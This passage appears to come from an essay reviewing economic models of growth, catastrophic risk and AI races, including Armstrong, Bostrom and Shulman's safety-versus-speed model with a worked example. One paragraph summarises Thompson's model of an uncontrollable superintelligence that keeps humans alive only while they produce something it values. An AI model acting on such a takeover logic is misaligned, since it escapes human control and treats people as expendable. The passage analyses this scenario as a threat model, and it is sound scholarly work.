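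Poor societies prefer more consumption to more safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they start paying for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, like the "environmental Kuznets curve" that some economists use to describe pollution. This pattern requires γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less, the risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.

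In the simulation with γ at 1.5 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today, the risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would immediately raise the yearly risk to about 0.12%, but it would raise the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points because people would skip ten dangerous years.

The formulas imply that the cost of safety eventually slows consumption growth to 0.8% a year, compared with the 2% that technology allows. The share of potential consumption that people keep therefore halves about every 58 years, while the yearly risk falls by just 0.4% a year.

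Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, there is no trade-off between higher consumption and survival.

#### How far this applies to AI

The argument is about progress in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which everything speeds up except safety, and this reduces the chance of survival to zero. An AI race looks more like this example than like balanced growth, since it could speed up one dangerous technology while the science of controlling it lags behind.

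It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. Ten launches of new AI systems, each with a 1% risk of extinction, leave about a 90% chance of survival whether they take ten years or a hundred. Skipping some launches would lower the total risk, but speeding them up would not, and would raise it if hurried launches are more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can offset much of the risk from speed. With the values in their simulation, and once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless the danger rises faster than the fifth power of the speed of progress. But the model assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

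The philosopher Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model assumed that consumption drives the risk, when technology is the more plausible cause (*Summary: High risk, low reward*). In the 2024 model, technology itself is dangerous, which answers this objection.

A bigger problem is that the argument assumes good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who sees the danger, controls the whole economy and spends the right amount on safety. Growiec and Prettner also think risk could rise and then fall, unless a failure to coordinate prevents the safety spending. A race between countries is an obvious example of such a failure, so the argument supports growth in a well-governed world much more strongly than it supports a faster race today.

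Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a different reason why more capability need not mean more harm. Even an AI that cares nothing for people might let them live and work, as a long-lived ruler taxes subjects instead of taking everything they own. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that doesn't care about its future income. The AI's restraint depends on people producing something it wants. If robots could do the same work with fewer resources, even a patient AI would have little reason to keep people alive, and such robots become more likely as AI grows more capable.

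### When each state decides for itself

A state gains by racing if the advantage is worth more than the risk that its own racing adds, even when the combined risk leaves every country worse off. More capable AI can widen this gap between individual and collective interest. With γ at 2, a single planner wouldn't accept more than a 7.1% risk, even for infinite wealth. Two countries that each expected infinite wealth would both race as long as each added less than 7.1%, so the total risk could reach almost 14%. With ten countries it could reach 52%, far more than the prize would justify, and each country would still gain by racing.

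Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that in a race to deploy first, the severity of a shared catastrophe can have no effect on the decision. Each side compares going first with letting its rival go first, and suffers the catastrophe in both cases. A more severe catastrophe then deters neither side and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss. Tan expects that smaller disasters won't deter them either, as long as the winner still takes everything. Sharing the prize or making developers liable for harm would help. The result assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, so severity matters again if holding back can persuade the rival to do the same.

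The number of competitors has a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too.

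#### A worked example

These models mostly take the size of the danger as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it depends on how much safety the racing teams choose. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

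Take two teams that don't know how skilled either of them is, with e and μ both at 1. If both are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of winning and succeeding. Now one team cuts its safety by 0.01:

1. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01.
2. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one point more likely. This costs 0.005.

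Each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, so both do. But lower safety also makes winning worth less, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The two effects balance when s × e / μ = 1/2, which here means a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's chance of winning with an AI that works has fallen from 50% to 25%, without either gaining an advantage over the other.

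With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if that is negative. With μ at 1:

| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |

More capable AI could raise e, because losing to a rival with a decisive military advantage is worse than losing to one with a slightly better chatbot. If e rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk with two teams goes from zero to 50%, even though the technology is no harder to make safe. The prize and the danger are therefore linked, because a larger stake in winning the race makes the teams less careful.

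#### Small leads and shared information

The most skilled team doesn't always win in practice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of how decisive a lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

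Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their main results openly. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later tested a bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI companies become similarly sure of what it takes to build the next system, the same shift could happen even if the prize stays the same.

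The danger is also greater if the loser's tests, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. When both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, each side chooses half as much safety as before, because its own precautions now protect it less. In the worked example, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%.

Knowing a rival's strength can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race, since a state that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead and one that is far behind has little to gain from neglecting safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a weak laggard doesn't use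 a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Two states in an AI race have the strongest reason to cut safety when they learn they are nearly tied. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than secrecy in most races, but more dangerous when a small lead is decisive and the rivals are very hostile. Bostrom estimates that current leads in AI are a few months. If a lead that small could decide the race, letting each side see how close the other is might make both less careful.
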